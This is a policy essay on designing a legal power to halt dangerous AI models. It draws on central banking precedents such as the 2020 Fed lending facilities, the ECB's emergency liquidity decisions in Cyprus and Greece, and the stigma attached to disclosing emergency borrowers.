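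The Fed has the independence that cabinet members lack, but it has little expertise in AI. Its governors might also lose their protection from removal if the Fed took on the job of halting AI models. Jones Day (2026) notes that both concurring and dissenting justices in *Cook* saw open questions about how much executive power the Fed can hold while its governors keep that protection. Roberts based the exception on the Fed's role in monetary policy, which has nothing to do with halting AI models. Giving the Fed this task could therefore also put its independence in banking at risk.

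A congressional committee can't be the second party that must agree, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot control executive decisions by a vote of one chamber. To end or extend a particular halt, Congress would generally have to pass a bill and send it to the President.

The remaining option is judges. Federal judges hold office for life, and Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts named their courts, along with the Fed, as examples of offices that don't necessarily carry executive power. A specialised court whose judges served fixed terms could develop more technical expertise, but the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect such judges from dismissal, so ordinary federal judges are the safer choice. They would need their own technical advisers, or they would rely on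 the Secretary's briefing and repeat its mistakes. The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and a judge could question them directly, although they too would work for the executive.

### Starting a halt or extending one

On the figures above, requiring two independent approvals before a halt begins would raise the share of justified halts that never happen from 10% to 19%. That is a serious drawback if the model could cause a catastrophe within days. If the second approval is needed only to extend a halt, 90% of justified halts still start at once, and only 9% of unjustified ones last beyond the first period.

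The Bank of England worked roughly this way in 1866, when it lent from its reserve on its own authority but needed the finance minister's permission to exceed the limit on the notes it could issue. American surveillance law has a more exact precedent. The Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply to a special court of sitting federal judges within seven days. If the judges refuse or do not rule in time, the surveillance must stop.

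The compromise between the two US proposals for AI, a seven-day halt that only a court can extend, would work in almost the same way. The Secretary would have to send the judge the evidence within two or three days. The judge would need a fixed deadline for ruling, because otherwise a dangerous model could return to service because the court was busy. A second signature might still make sense at the start for very broad orders, such as one that stops all of a company's internal use.

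Requiring a judge's approval would not make a Secretary halt a dangerous model if the Secretary refused to act. Britain's power of direction addresses the equivalent problem in banking. The US President already has an informal version of that power, and reportedly told Lutnick to act in June. Congress could require the President to put any such instruction in writing and send it to the committees that receive the halt order, so that they know whose decision to examine.

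## Expiry dates: the end of the 2020 lending facilities

An official who must agree to extend a measure can end it by doing nothing. In November 2020, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin declined to extend five of the Fed's pandemic lending programmes, although the Fed wanted to keep them.

### Large limits and small loans

The five programmes relied on money from the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020. The Treasury used the money to buy stakes in the companies through which the Fed bought bonds and made loans, and any losses would come out of those stakes first. The figures below come from *Treasury and Federal Reserve Financial Assistance in Title IV* (Scott, Labonte and colleagues, 2021).

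| Programme | Announced limit, $ billion | Treasury pledge, $ billion | Outstanding on 30 December 2020, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary and Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facilities (company debt) | 750 | 75 | 14.1 |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (bundles of loans) | 100 | 10 | 4.1 |
| Main Street Lending Program (small and medium-sized businesses) | 600 | 75 | 16.5 |
| Municipal Liquidity Facility (states and cities) | 500 | 35 | 6.4 |
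| Total | 1,950 | 195 | 41.1 |

The programmes ended the year with about 2% of the announced total on loan. Scott and colleagues suggest the share was so low because markets recovered soon after the Fed announced the programmes, and private lenders then offered better terms than the Fed did.

The announcements probably caused part of that recovery. Boyarchenko, Kovner and Shachar (2020), in *It's What You Say and What You Buy*, found that companies could sell new bonds more easily once the Fed had announced its corporate programmes, especially companies that had to refinance before 2022. *Municipal Markets and the Municipal Liquidity Facility* reports a similar link between news of the municipal programme and better conditions for state and city debt. Bordo and Duca estimate that without that programme, municipal bond yields could have risen by up to 8 percentage points more, according to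 Brookings' *How well did the Fed's intervention in the municipal bond market work*. Their figure may be too high, because it relies on the past relationship between unemployment and yields, and the job losses of spring 2020 were far outside the normal range. Still, all three studies suggest that a programme can calm a market while lending very little, so low lending didn't prove that the programmes were useless.

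### Mnuchin's letter and Powell's reply

Most of these programmes were due to stop lending around the end of September 2020. In July the Federal Reserve extended them to 31 December, the date already set for the municipal programme (Federal Reserve, 2020).

On 19 November Mnuchin wrote to Powell, the Fed's chair, asking him to extend the four programmes that did not use CARES Act money by 90 days and to return the unused funds from the five that did. Congress could then spend $455 billion on other things, including $26 billion the Treasury had not used for direct loans, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Letter from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Status of Facilities* (2020). Mnuchin's legal reason was that Congress had meant the lending to stop on 31 December. His economic reason was that "financial conditions are quite strong" and companies now needed grants more than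 loans, as he said in an interview quoted in Bond Case Briefs' *Mnuchin-Powell Split Shows Rare Discord as Economy Struggles* (2020).

The Fed publicly objected, in what Banking Dive called a "swift rebuke". Its officials had said that week that the programmes should continue, and they had not expected the announcement, according to Reuters' *Investors bet on credit*.

Powell gave way the next day and agreed to return the money, but he did not endorse Mnuchin's view of the law. In *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities*, Powell (2020) wrote that Mnuchin had "indicated" that limits on his authority prevented new loans after December. He added that the Treasury still had its Exchange Stabilization Fund, an older source of money it had used in March, to support any programme the Fed might need. On 30 November, after a unanimous vote by the Fed's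 Board, Mnuchin approved the extension of the other four programmes to the end of March (Lang, 2020, *Fed, Treasury agree to extend four lending facilities to March 31*).

Markets barely moved. The ten-year government bond yield fell 0.02 percentage points to 0.83%, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Investors Say Fed Backstops Removed by Treasury Were Little Used* (2020), and share index futures also fell. The corporate and municipal bond markets, which were about to lose their backstop, held steady the next morning. *Weekly Municipal Monitor* (Amodeo, 2020) found municipal yields generally unchanged over the following week.

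This calm supports Mnuchin's claim that markets had recovered, but it is weak evidence about the downsides of closing the programmes, because a backstop is most valuable in a panic and no new panic in these markets followed. Investors may also have expected the next administration to reopen the programmes.

### Did the law require the closure?

Section 4029 of the CARES Act ended the authority "to make new loans, loan guarantees, or other investments" on 31 December. Mnuchin, who had helped draft the section, read it as covering the programmes' own lending.

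Sykes (2020), in *Section 4029 of the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act*, a legal memo for a House subcommittee, concluded that a court would probably disagree. The authority in question belonged to the Treasury, while the Fed's power to lend came from Section 13(3). The deadline therefore stopped the Treasury from investing more money in the programmes, but the programmes could keep lending what they already had. Sykes also pointed to a Senate bill from September that would have banned new lending after 4 January 2021, which would have been unnecessary if the CARES Act already contained such a ban.

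The counter-argument relied on another clause, which restricted the use of any "remaining funds" after 2020. A group of senators had cited that clause in a letter to Mnuchin and Powell. Sykes replied that "remaining funds" most naturally meant money the Treasury had not yet invested.

Sykes's reading of the statute is better than Mnuchin's, but Mnuchin didn't need a legal argument to end the programmes. Under the Fed's own rules, they would end unless the Treasury Secretary agreed to extend them, so he could have refused. By citing the statute, he presented his own choice as a legal duty. A court was also unlikely to correct him because, as Sykes notes, it is hard to see who could have shown the concrete injury needed to sue.

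Mnuchin's decision could still be reversed. President-elect Biden was due to take office 62 days after the letter, and Janet Yellen was expected to be his Treasury Secretary. The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown argued in Brookings' *What's next for the Treasury-Fed COVID-19 lending facilities* that Yellen would have a strong case for restoring the money.

### Congress bars the copies

Congress removed that option in a spending law enacted on 27 December, four days before the deadline. The law did four things:

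- It cancelled $429 billion of the CARES Act money.
- It banned new lending through the five programmes after 31 December, except for Main Street loans that banks had submitted by 14 December.
- It stopped the Fed from changing the programmes' terms or moving their money into new ones.
- It barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund for any programme that is "the same as" one of the five. It made an exception for the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility, which dates from the 2008 crisis.

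The last of these removed an option that Mnuchin had left open in November, when he said that the Fed could use that fund to re-establish any of the programmes if the Treasury Secretary approved.

Senator Pat Toomey, the main author of these provisions, worried that House Democrats' proposals for cheap ten-year loans to states and cities would make the Fed "the lender of first resort" (Route Fifty, *End Nears for Fed’s Municipal Lending Program* (2020)). He told the Senate that a future programme would be "the same as" an old one if it had the same purpose, and that the Fed could not replicate the four facilities without approval from Congress (Congressional Record (2020)).

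The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, is narrower than Toomey's account. It bars the use of one fund for programmes that are "the same as" those of 2020 but doesn't ban the programmes themselves, so the Fed could still open a similar one without that fund if the Treasury Secretary agreed. It also doesn't define "the same as". The 2020 programme, for example, bought short-term debt from cities of at least 250,000 people. If the Fed now offered ten-year loans to cities of 100,000, Toomey would call the two programmes the same, but a lawyer could point to the different borrowers and loans.

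### A date, a condition and a default

The Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting* (2015) records that the Fed added a time limit to its rules for lending programmes that year. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability and terms of credit* (2022), a programme must stop lending within a year of its first loan unless it is renewed. To renew it, five Board members must find that unusual and exigent circumstances continue and that the programme still helps, and the Treasury Secretary must approve. The Board must also review each programme at least every six months and end it promptly if conditions no longer warrant it.

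A programme with an expiry date ends unless it is renewed. Those who want it to continue must therefore get it renewed, and anyone whose agreement is required can block the renewal.

The effective deadline can also come earlier than the official one. Route Fifty reported that states and cities had to notify the Fed at least 30 days before the municipal programme closed if they wanted to borrow, so their last chance came at the start of December. Other borrowers seem to have hurried to get loans before the deadline. The programmes had lent $25 billion when Mnuchin wrote his letter, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Seeks to Wind Down Emergency Credit Facilities* (2020), and had $41.1 billion outstanding six weeks later.

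### What happens when a halt expires

Borrowers lose a source of help when a lending programme expires, but officials can usually restore it within days. If an AI halt expires, a possibly dangerous model comes back into use, and a new order may be too late if someone has already copied the model or used it in an attack.

Waiting also does less to reduce the risk from a model than from a financial panic. Panics usually fade, so after six months the Fed can learn something by checking whether markets have recovered. A model that can plan a cyberattack will still be able to do so after 90 days on a server. The risk falls only if someone acts, for instance if the developer adds safeguards or other companies fix the software the model could attack. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier while its models were offline. Without such work, an expiry date would have released the same model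 with the same weakness.

A fixed expiry date at least forces the government to review the halt. Congress could instead let a halt last until the developer proves the model safe, but no test can prove that a model is harmless, and an official could keep asking for more proof. The FRONTIER Act uses a fixed date and requires a new finding on current facts for each renewal.

The effect of an expiry date depends largely on what counts as current evidence for renewal. If the Secretary had to produce new facts, the halt on a model that was as dangerous as before would expire because there would be nothing new to report. Renewal would be a formality, however, if the Secretary could put a new date on the old finding. A better rule would require the overseer to repeat the original tests on the model with its latest safeguards, and would allow renewal if the result was just as bad. These tests require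 running the model, so even a halt on all internal use would need an exception for testing.

Shorter orders are not always safer, because each renewal gives the reviewer another chance to release a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose a reviewer correctly renews 95% of halts on dangerous models but also wrongly renews 50% of halts on harmless ones. Suppose too that a model stays free once released. Over one year, the results depend on how long each order lasts:

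| Length of orders | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Average time a harmless model is halted |
|---|---|---|
| One month each | 43% | 2 months |
| Three months each | 14% | 5.6 months |
| One, two, three, then six months | 14% | 3.5 months |

Orders that start short and grow longer work better here than a series of three-month orders, because harmless models are released sooner with no greater risk of releasing a dangerous one. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this pattern, with a first order of 45 days and later orders of 90 days each.

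### Renewal without end

The table is based on the assumption that the reviewer thinks afresh each time. If the same Secretary rereads the same file, the answer will probably not change, and a harmless model could stay halted all year. The Fed's record gives some reason to worry. In 2008 the Fed often announced end dates for its programmes and typically revised them as circumstances changed, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those extensions may well have been justified, but they show that an end date does little by itself to stop officials who want to continue. A Secretary who has called a model dangerous has an extra reason to renew the halt, since the public will blame whoever lifted it if something goes wrong.

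An official can also avoid renewal by issuing a new order under a different name. The FRONTIER Act restricts repeated provisional orders against the same activity, but a Secretary might get around this by halting a model's deployment first and its internal use later. One remedy, based on Toomey's test, is to compare the orders' purposes. Congress could require a judge's approval once a model has spent more than a set total of days under orders aimed at the same danger. The Secretary would have to describe the danger precisely in the first order. If the description were only "cyber risk", an unrelated cyber threat a year later would count as the same danger.

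A judge would be a better choice than Congress to approve long halts. Congress decided what would happen to the 2020 lending programmes only four days before they were due to expire, in a law that also funded much of the government. If a halt needed an Act of Congress to continue, a dispute over unrelated spending could allow a dangerous model back on sale.

But a judge can't extend an order if the Secretary never asks. A Secretary might let a justified halt lapse to please a company, or because a new administration is about to take office. Members of the public would probably struggle to sue, for the reason Sykes gave in 2020. The Fed must publish its reasons within seven days of renewing a programme, but the rule doesn't require it to give reasons when it lets one lapse. For AI, Congress could require the Secretary to publish the latest test results and a decision on whether to seek an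 extension two weeks before any halt expires, so that there is time to object.

Congress could also change what happens when a halt expires. Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again several days before he lifted the controls on both models. A law could similarly require 30 days of access for approved users only after every expired halt, before general release. A Secretary's inaction would then not release a dangerous model straight to the public. The law would need to prevent the Secretary from extending the 30 days, which would continue the halt without renewing it.

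## The power to withhold: the European Central Bank in Cyprus and Greece

Mnuchin closed lending programmes that most borrowers no longer needed. The European Central Bank (ECB), by contrast, has restricted or threatened to stop loans that a country's banks needed to survive, while its government was negotiating a bailout with the rest of the euro area. It did this to Cyprus in 2013 and Greece in 2015, and both governments accepted terms they had resisted. A bank that nobody else will lend to has to close when its emergency loans stop, so these cases resemble an AI halt more closely than a central bank rescue does.

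### Who bears the risk and who can object

Euro area banks normally borrow from the area's national central banks against collateral on an approved list, and the central banks share any losses. A bank that runs out of approved collateral can ask its national central bank for emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). Under the ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024), that central bank bears the whole risk unless its government or another party guarantees the loan.

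The ECB still has a say because ELA creates new euros, which could disturb monetary policy for every country that uses the currency. Article 14.4 of its statute lets a national central bank take on extra functions such as ELA unless the ECB's Governing Council finds, by two-thirds of the votes cast, that they interfere with the "objectives and tasks" of the central banking system. The Governing Council consists of the ECB's six executives and the heads of the national central banks. If 21 members vote, 14 must object to block a loan, so eight supporters are enough to let it proceed.

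A national central bank must report any ELA within two business days. It must tell the ECB beforehand if the total for one bank will exceed €500 million, and above €2 billion the Governing Council has 24 hours to forbid the loan. In a long crisis, the national central bank can instead ask the Governing Council to accept, for a short period, any lending up to a ceiling. The Governing Council reviewed Greece's ceiling every two weeks, according to the Yale New Bagehot case study *Greece*.

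The borrower must also be solvent. The EU treaty forbids central banks to finance governments, and the ECB counts lending to an insolvent bank as a breach of that ban. Under the 2024 agreement, a bank is solvent if it meets four minimum capital ratios. A bank below these minimums can still qualify if it has a "credible prospect of recapitalisation", normally within 24 weeks. But if the new capital has to come from a government that is itself short of money, the bank's solvency depends on whether that government can reach a deal with foreign lenders.

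### Cyprus: four days to agree

Cypriot banks held a lot of Greek government debt and lost more than €4 billion, about a quarter of Cyprus's annual output, when Greece cut what it owed to private bondholders in early 2012. Laiki, one of the two largest banks, ran out of approved collateral and turned to the Central Bank of Cyprus for emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). Laiki's ELA rose from €3.8 billion in May 2012 to €9.6 billion on 3 July, according to *K. Chrysostomides & Co. and Others v Council and Others*, a 2018 judgment of the General Court, the EU's lower court.

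In June 2012 the Cypriot government put €1.8 billion into Laiki and asked the other euro countries for a rescue. On 16 March 2013 their finance ministers, who meet as the Eurogroup, welcomed a deal that included a levy on bank deposits. The Cypriot parliament rejected the levy three days later, by which time the government had closed the banks to prevent a run.

On Thursday 21 March, the ECB announced that it would allow the existing level of ELA only until Monday 25 March. After that, it would consider ELA only if Cyprus had a rescue programme that would make the banks solvent, according to the ECB's *Governing Council decision on Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (2013). Laiki owed €9.5 billion in ELA at the time, and Bank of Cyprus, the other large bank, owed €1.9 billion.

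Parliament passed a law on restructuring banks the next day, and on 25 March the Eurogroup announced new terms. Cyprus would get up to €10 billion, but none of it could go to these two banks. The authorities would wind up Laiki and move its sound business to Bank of Cyprus, along with €9 billion of its ELA debt. Depositors in both banks would keep everything up to €100,000, while shareholders, bondholders and larger depositors would bear the losses.

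Suppose a small company had €300,000 in Bank of Cyprus. It kept the insured €100,000. The plan turned 37.5% of the other €200,000, or €75,000, into shares in the damaged bank, and let the authorities convert a further €45,000 if needed. They converted more deposits that July. If the company had banked with Laiki, its entire uninsured €200,000 could have gone towards the cost of winding up the bank.

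The ECB had a strong reason to stop lending to Laiki, but much the same reason had existed for months. Cyprus Profile (2014) describes a leaked May 2012 document in which the Central Bank of Cyprus reported that a €3.65 billion loss had wiped out Laiki's capital. According to Financial Mirror's *ELA plays stabilizing role and prevents disorderly default of the state* (2013), the Central Bank of Cyprus later maintained that both banks had counted as solvent for ELA until parliament rejected the first deal. That makes sense if new capital was on its way until the vote, but it also means that the vote made the banks insolvent without any change in their loans.

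The ECB had no power to supervise banks in 2013 and relied on national supervisors to tell it which ones were solvent. When a committee of the European Parliament asked about Laiki, the ECB replied that the Central Bank of Cyprus was solely responsible for the loans (Cyprus Profile's *Central Bank defends Laiki Bank's ELA* (2014)). The Central Bank of Cyprus did make the decision to lend on its own, but the Governing Council could have objected at any point in 2012, and it chose to act two days after the Cypriot parliament's vote.

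### Greece: eighteen days at the same ceiling

In January 2015 Greek voters elected a government that opposed the spending cuts in the country's bailout. In February the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds as collateral for ordinary loans because it doubted that Greece would comply with the bailout's terms. The banks had to use ELA instead, and by June they had borrowed €87 billion.

Late that month, talks with the creditors broke down and the government called a referendum on their terms. On Sunday 28 June, the ECB kept the ceiling at Friday's level (ECB, *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level*, 2015). The Bank of Greece had reportedly asked for another €6 billion (General Court, 2016). Savers were withdrawing money quickly, and banks that could not borrow more would soon have run out of cash. The government closed the banks, restricted transfers abroad and limited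 withdrawals to €60 a day.

| Date in 2015 | What happened | ELA ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Last decision before the freeze | About €89 billion |
| 28 June | The ECB freezes the ceiling and Greece closes its banks | Unchanged |
| 6 July | The day after voters reject the creditors' terms, the ECB keeps the freeze | Unchanged |
| 16 July | The ECB allows more lending after the Greek parliament adopts the first reforms | Up €900 million |
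| 22 July | The ECB allows more again, with the banks open but restrictions still in place | Up another €900 million |

On 6 July the ECB left the ceiling unchanged but tightened the terms of borrowing. Its *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015) reports that it changed the haircuts on the banks' collateral. The ECB's president, Mario Draghi, later confirmed that it had raised them, so the banks could borrow less against the same assets.

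The increase of 16 July was only 1% of the ceiling and covered one week. In Draghi and Constâncio's *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)* (2015), Draghi explained that the ECB wanted to see how the situation developed. He said votes in several parliaments and a short-term loan to Greece had restored the conditions for more ELA. BBVA Research's *ECB Watch* (2015) points out that the ECB acted after the Eurogroup had welcomed the Greek vote. The second increase, a week later, was enough to keep the banks running but not to lift the restrictions, according to Protothema's *Another €900m in ECB liquidity funneled to Greek banks* (2015).

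### Did the rules require the freeze?

Critics say the ECB, an unelected body, used its control over the banks to force elected governments to accept terms. *The ECB and Financial Assistance Programmes* (Whelan, 2015), a paper for the European Parliament, calls the ECB's ability to restrict lending "perhaps the key bargaining chip" European governments had against Greece. ECB officials said their own rules forced them to cut off support, which Whelan calls "simply untrue". The ECB supervised the large Greek banks and had declared them solvent in late 2014. In earlier crises, central banks had also secured emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) with a claim on all of a bank's assets, so doubts about particular bonds need not have been decisive. Whelan thinks a promise to support the banks as long as they stayed solvent, even if the government defaulted, would have prevented the run.

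Draghi replied that ELA was "never meant to be unlimited and unconditional". The euro area's central banks already had about €130 billion at risk in Greece, more than the €120 billion that private savers kept in Greek banks. Some had wanted the ECB to cut ELA to zero, which Draghi said would have brought down the banking system at once. He conceded that Greek banks met the supervisor's capital ratios. But he said claims on the Greek state probably made up more than half of the largest banks' equity, so their future solvency depended on whether the government reached a deal.

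The guarantee behind the loans had the same weakness. The Bank of Greece bore the risk of ELA, with a guarantee from the Greek government, which was about to miss a payment to the International Monetary Fund. The ECB therefore had good reason to worry about further lending. That doesn't mean the rules required a freeze, since the banks passed the current solvency test and the ECB was relying on a forecast. The freeze also worsened the banks' prospects. Whelan reports that they later needed another €14 billion to withstand a severe downturn, and blames this largely on the restrictions on withdrawals and doubts about whether Greece would keep the euro.

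The ECB's defence is therefore stronger for Cyprus, where Laiki had lost its capital, than for Greece. But in both countries the ECB made the loans depend on a political agreement, and ordinary depositors suffered while politicians negotiated it.

Ireland had faced similar pressure in 2010, although the ECB never cut off its banks. In October, ECB president Jean-Claude Trichet wrote to the Irish finance minister that continued lending would depend partly on "fiscal consolidation" and "structural reforms". In a second letter, on 19 November, he said the banks would keep their support only if Ireland applied for a rescue. Whelan accepts that Ireland needed the rescue anyway.

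A further demand is harder to defend. The ECB is generally understood to have threatened to withdraw its support if Irish banks did not repay their senior bondholders in full, although this condition was not in the official rescue programme. Whelan cites an estimate that full repayment cost Irish taxpayers about €4 billion. It did nothing to make the banks solvent or to secure the central bank's loans, though the ECB had a serious concern that a default would threaten financial stability across Europe.

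### What the courts and the Parliament changed

The people who sued over these decisions lost, mostly because the courts held that national governments had chosen the harmful measures themselves. An Athens consulting firm challenged the Greek freeze after it was unable to use €10,582.84 of its money abroad. In July 2016 the General Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the freeze was lawful, reasoning that the Greek authorities could have chosen measures other than closing the banks, such as limiting withdrawals. The government did have a choice, but only among ways to ration cash that the ECB would not let the Bank of Greece supply.

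A bank would have had a better chance in court than a depositor. Peers (2015), writing during the freeze, thought a Greek bank could easily show that the decision concerned it directly, but no bank had sued. A bank that depends on emergency loans has an obvious reason not to sue the institution that can stop the loans.

The Cypriot depositors got slightly further. The ECB argued that its statement of 21 March had only declared an intention, but the General Court held that it reflected a decision to oppose the existing level of ELA from 26 March. The court found that this decision imposed only an "obligation of results", meaning that Cyprus had to make the banks solvent but could decide how. The ECB had therefore not required the losses. In December 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in its *Judgment in Joined Cases C-597/18 P* (2020), dismissed the depositors' final appeal.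 It ruled that the measures had not violated their right to property, and that the Eurogroup is too informal a body to make the EU liable for damages.

The public never saw the legal advice the ECB had received on its ELA powers. Yanis Varoufakis, the Greek finance minister during the freeze, and Fabio De Masi, a German politician, asked for an outside adviser's opinion written before the freeze. The General Court let the ECB keep it secret to protect its "space to think" (Canepa and Siebelt (2019), *EU court shields ECB from disclosing key document in Greek crisis*). The Court of Justice dismissed their appeal the following year (FRA's *CJEU Case C-342/19 P / Judgment* (2020)). Varoufakis (2019), in *EU court defends the ECB's right to cover up its illegal closure*, objects that a power to close a country's banks "behind closed doors" is inconsistent with democracy. Institutions need frank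 legal advice, but that need is a weaker reason for secrecy once the decision is several years old.

The European Parliament could ask questions and commission research, but its committee could not overturn an ELA decision. Whelan recommended to Parliament that the ECB stop helping to set budget and reform conditions for rescues, and that it run ELA itself, with losses shared across the euro area. Under the 2024 agreement, national central banks still make the loans and bear the losses.

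Disclosure improved more than court review did. In November 2014 the ECB released Trichet's two letters, after refusing for years. In July 2015 Draghi promised more openness about ELA, since secrecy made sense for one troubled bank but not for a whole country's banking system. The ECB then published its full ELA agreement for the first time (ECB (2017)). In 2024 it added a fourth ratio, of a bank's capital to its total exposures, to the solvency test (ECB (2024)).

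These published tests let outsiders check a claim that a bank is insolvent. They would not have prevented the Greek freeze, because Article 14.4 allows the Governing Council to object for reasons other than insolvency. National central banks may now publish the ceiling and the total they have lent but should not refer to the Governing Council's assessments or decisions, so savers could learn the limit on their banks' borrowing but not the reason for it.

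### Keeping unrelated demands out of a halt

A company under an AI halt would be in a similar position to the Greek banks. It would lose money every day, and the official who could end the halt may want something else from it, as Lutnick may have when Anthropic promised computing power for government research.

The FRONTIER Act would already require a halt order to state what the developer must do to have it lifted. Congress could add that each condition must be necessary to remove the danger named in the order. Suppose an overseer halts a model because a jailbreak lets it write attack software:

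| Condition for lifting the halt | Would the danger remain without it? |
|---|---|
| Block the jailbreak in at least 99% of tests | Yes |
| Let government testers confirm the result | Possibly, because nobody else would have checked the repair |
| Report future jailbreaks within a day | Not from this jailbreak, though reports might prevent the next one |
| Provide computing power for government research | No |
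| Accept new terms in a military contract | No |

The overseer could impose the first two conditions. The duty to report would belong in a general rule for all developers, and the overseer could not demand the last two at all. American courts already apply a similar test to building permits. A city that demands land in return for a permit must show that the demand is related and roughly proportionate to the harm the building would cause.

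An official could stretch such a test. In Greece, the banks depended on the state, and the state's credit depended on the economy, so the ECB could connect almost any economic reform to the banks' solvency. An AI overseer could likewise argue that nearly any concession improves national security. To prevent this, Congress could require each condition to reduce the stated danger directly, before the order is due to expire. Under an equivalent rule for banks, the ECB could have insisted on new capital, but not on reforms that might strengthen the economy years later.

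The order should also specify the required result and leave the method to the developer, who knows the model best. The court credited the ECB with doing this in Cyprus, but four days left little real choice of method. An overseer would need to give the developer enough time and promptly test a proposed repair whenever the developer asks.

Restoring access to a model in stages can prolong the pressure on the company. There are good safety reasons to return the model to a few trusted users first, but if the overseer invents new conditions at each stage, the company has to keep bargaining. The overseer could avoid this by publishing the conditions for every stage in the original halt order.

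Whelan's proposal to take the ECB out of rescue negotiations suggests another safeguard, keeping the power to halt away from officials who bargain with the company over other matters. The Pentagon was negotiating contract terms with Anthropic when it designated the company a supply chain risk. The Commerce Secretary also promotes American exports and takes part in trade talks. If another country's hospitals and banks used an American model to protect their networks, a halt that applied only to foreign users could pressure that country's government during a tariff dispute, much as the freeze on ELA put pressure on Athens. A law could prevent this by forbidding an overseer to single out users by country without evidence that access from that country creates the danger.

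None of these rules would cover a threat that succeeds without being carried out. Ireland applied for a rescue without losing its loans, so a court had no cut-off to review. Similarly, an overseer could telephone a developer, mention a possible halt and obtain a promise without issuing an order. Congress could require officials to record any demand they make while a halt is in force or under discussion, and to send the record to its committees within days. It could also let a developer withdraw, without penalty, any promise that did not appear in an order. A developer might still keep such a promise for fear of the next halt, but the committees would know what the official had asked for.

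## Delayed disclosure: when the public learns who was helped

Irish voters waited four years to read the letters in which the ECB's president set conditions for supporting Ireland's banks. That secrecy mainly protected the ECB. Central banks have a better reason to hide the names of banks that borrow from them, because emergency help can cause a loss of confidence in the borrower, known as stigma. Since 2010, US law has taken a middle course by requiring the Fed to tell Congress about emergency loans within days but delaying the public release of borrowers' names for a year or more.

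### How a loan becomes a warning

The Fed lends to ordinary banks through a standing service called the discount window. A bank that uses it may be sound, but outsiders cannot see how good the bank's loans are, so they treat its borrowing as a sign of trouble.

Suppose 100 banks need cash and 10 of them are insolvent. If all 100 borrow from the central bank, any one borrower has a 10% chance of being insolvent. If 60 of the sound banks stay away because they fear being noticed, only 40 borrowers remain, and the chance rises to 25%. Borrowing then looks worse, which gives the remaining 30 sound banks a reason to stay away too.

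Central banks cannot fully prevent this by keeping borrowers' names secret, because the names can leak. *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues, 2011) gives several examples. In August 2007 the press reported that Deutsche Bank had used the discount window one business day earlier. The Fed also published weekly lending totals for each of its districts, which could reveal a large borrower outside New York. In Britain, the BBC revealed that the mortgage lender Northern Rock had received help from the Bank of England, and an official report later called the leak instrumental in Northern Rock's demise.

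### The lists of 1932

The Reconstruction Finance Corporation began lending to American banks in February 1932 and worked hard to hide their names, even sending messages in code. The law of 21 July 1932 that created Section 13(3) also required the corporation to report its borrowers to Congress. On 22 August the Clerk of the House of Representatives published a partial list on his own initiative, according to *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017). More lists followed that autumn and winter.

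Because the lists were partial, Anbil could compare named borrowers with unnamed ones. In *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), she finds that depositors withdrew more from the listed banks. In an earlier draft, she estimated that this lowered the banks' ratio of deposits to assets by 5 to 7%. The effect faded for the first banks listed once later lists named others. Anbil concludes that a lending programme that never revealed its borrowers would reduce stigma.

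Publication also discouraged banks from applying. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, used the corporation's index cards to count applications from five states. First-time applications fell from 3.45 a day before the lists were published to 0.60 a day afterwards. The total, including renewals and repeat requests, fell only from 4.71 to 4.03, because banks that had already borrowed kept applying. The corporation rejected applicants at the same rate as before, so fear of refusal does not explain the fall.

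Some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because banks in these states had already filed 696 first applications and fewer remained that had never applied. Using a statistical model that allows for the existing trend, Vossmeyer still estimates that publication raised the chance of a day with no new applicants by 23 percentage points.

Anbil and Vossmeyer then looked at which banks kept borrowing. Some banks could use the Fed's confidential discount window instead. In the Fed's southeastern district, banks whose names had come out were 52% more likely to borrow from the corporation again, presumably because they had less to hide. The banks that stayed with the corporation cut their safe assets as a share of total assets by 9 percentage points, while those that used the Fed kept theirs. As in the invented example, the list had made borrowing from the corporation a worse sign about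 a bank's health.

Not everyone agrees that the lists did harm. Vossmeyer cites a 2001 study by Mason that found positive effects among banks belonging to the Federal Reserve System. But these banks, unlike most in the country, could also borrow confidentially from the Fed.

### What banks paid to avoid the window

In December 2007 the Fed tried to avoid the stigma of discount window borrowing with the Term Auction Facility, which lent to the same banks against the same collateral. Banks bid at the same time every two weeks and received the money three days later, so taking part did not suggest that a bank urgently needed cash that day. No bank could take more than 10% of the total, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners.

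The auctions also let Armantier and his co-authors measure stigma. Every winner paid the same rate, set by the lowest successful bid. Suppose the discount window charges 5%. A bank that bids 4.9% pays less than 5% if it wins and can borrow at the window for 5% if it loses. A bank that bids 5.4% might pay 5.3%, a risk that makes sense only if it wants to avoid the window.

More than half of the bidders took that risk between December 2007 and September 2008. About half of these bidders did so in at least two-thirds of their auctions, so they were not simply making mistakes. On average, banks would pay an extra 0.44 percentage points to avoid the window. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the premium in the auctions reached at least 1.43 percentage points, which cost the winners $1.13 billion in extra interest per auction.

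The Fed was keeping borrowers' names secret in both places at the time. Secrecy alone had not removed the stigma of the discount window, but borrowing alongside many others seems to have removed much of it.

### How the names came out

Bloomberg News asked the Fed for its lending records in May 2008 under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued that November, and Fox News brought a similar case. The Fed replied that publishing borrowers' names could start runs and stop banks from borrowing.

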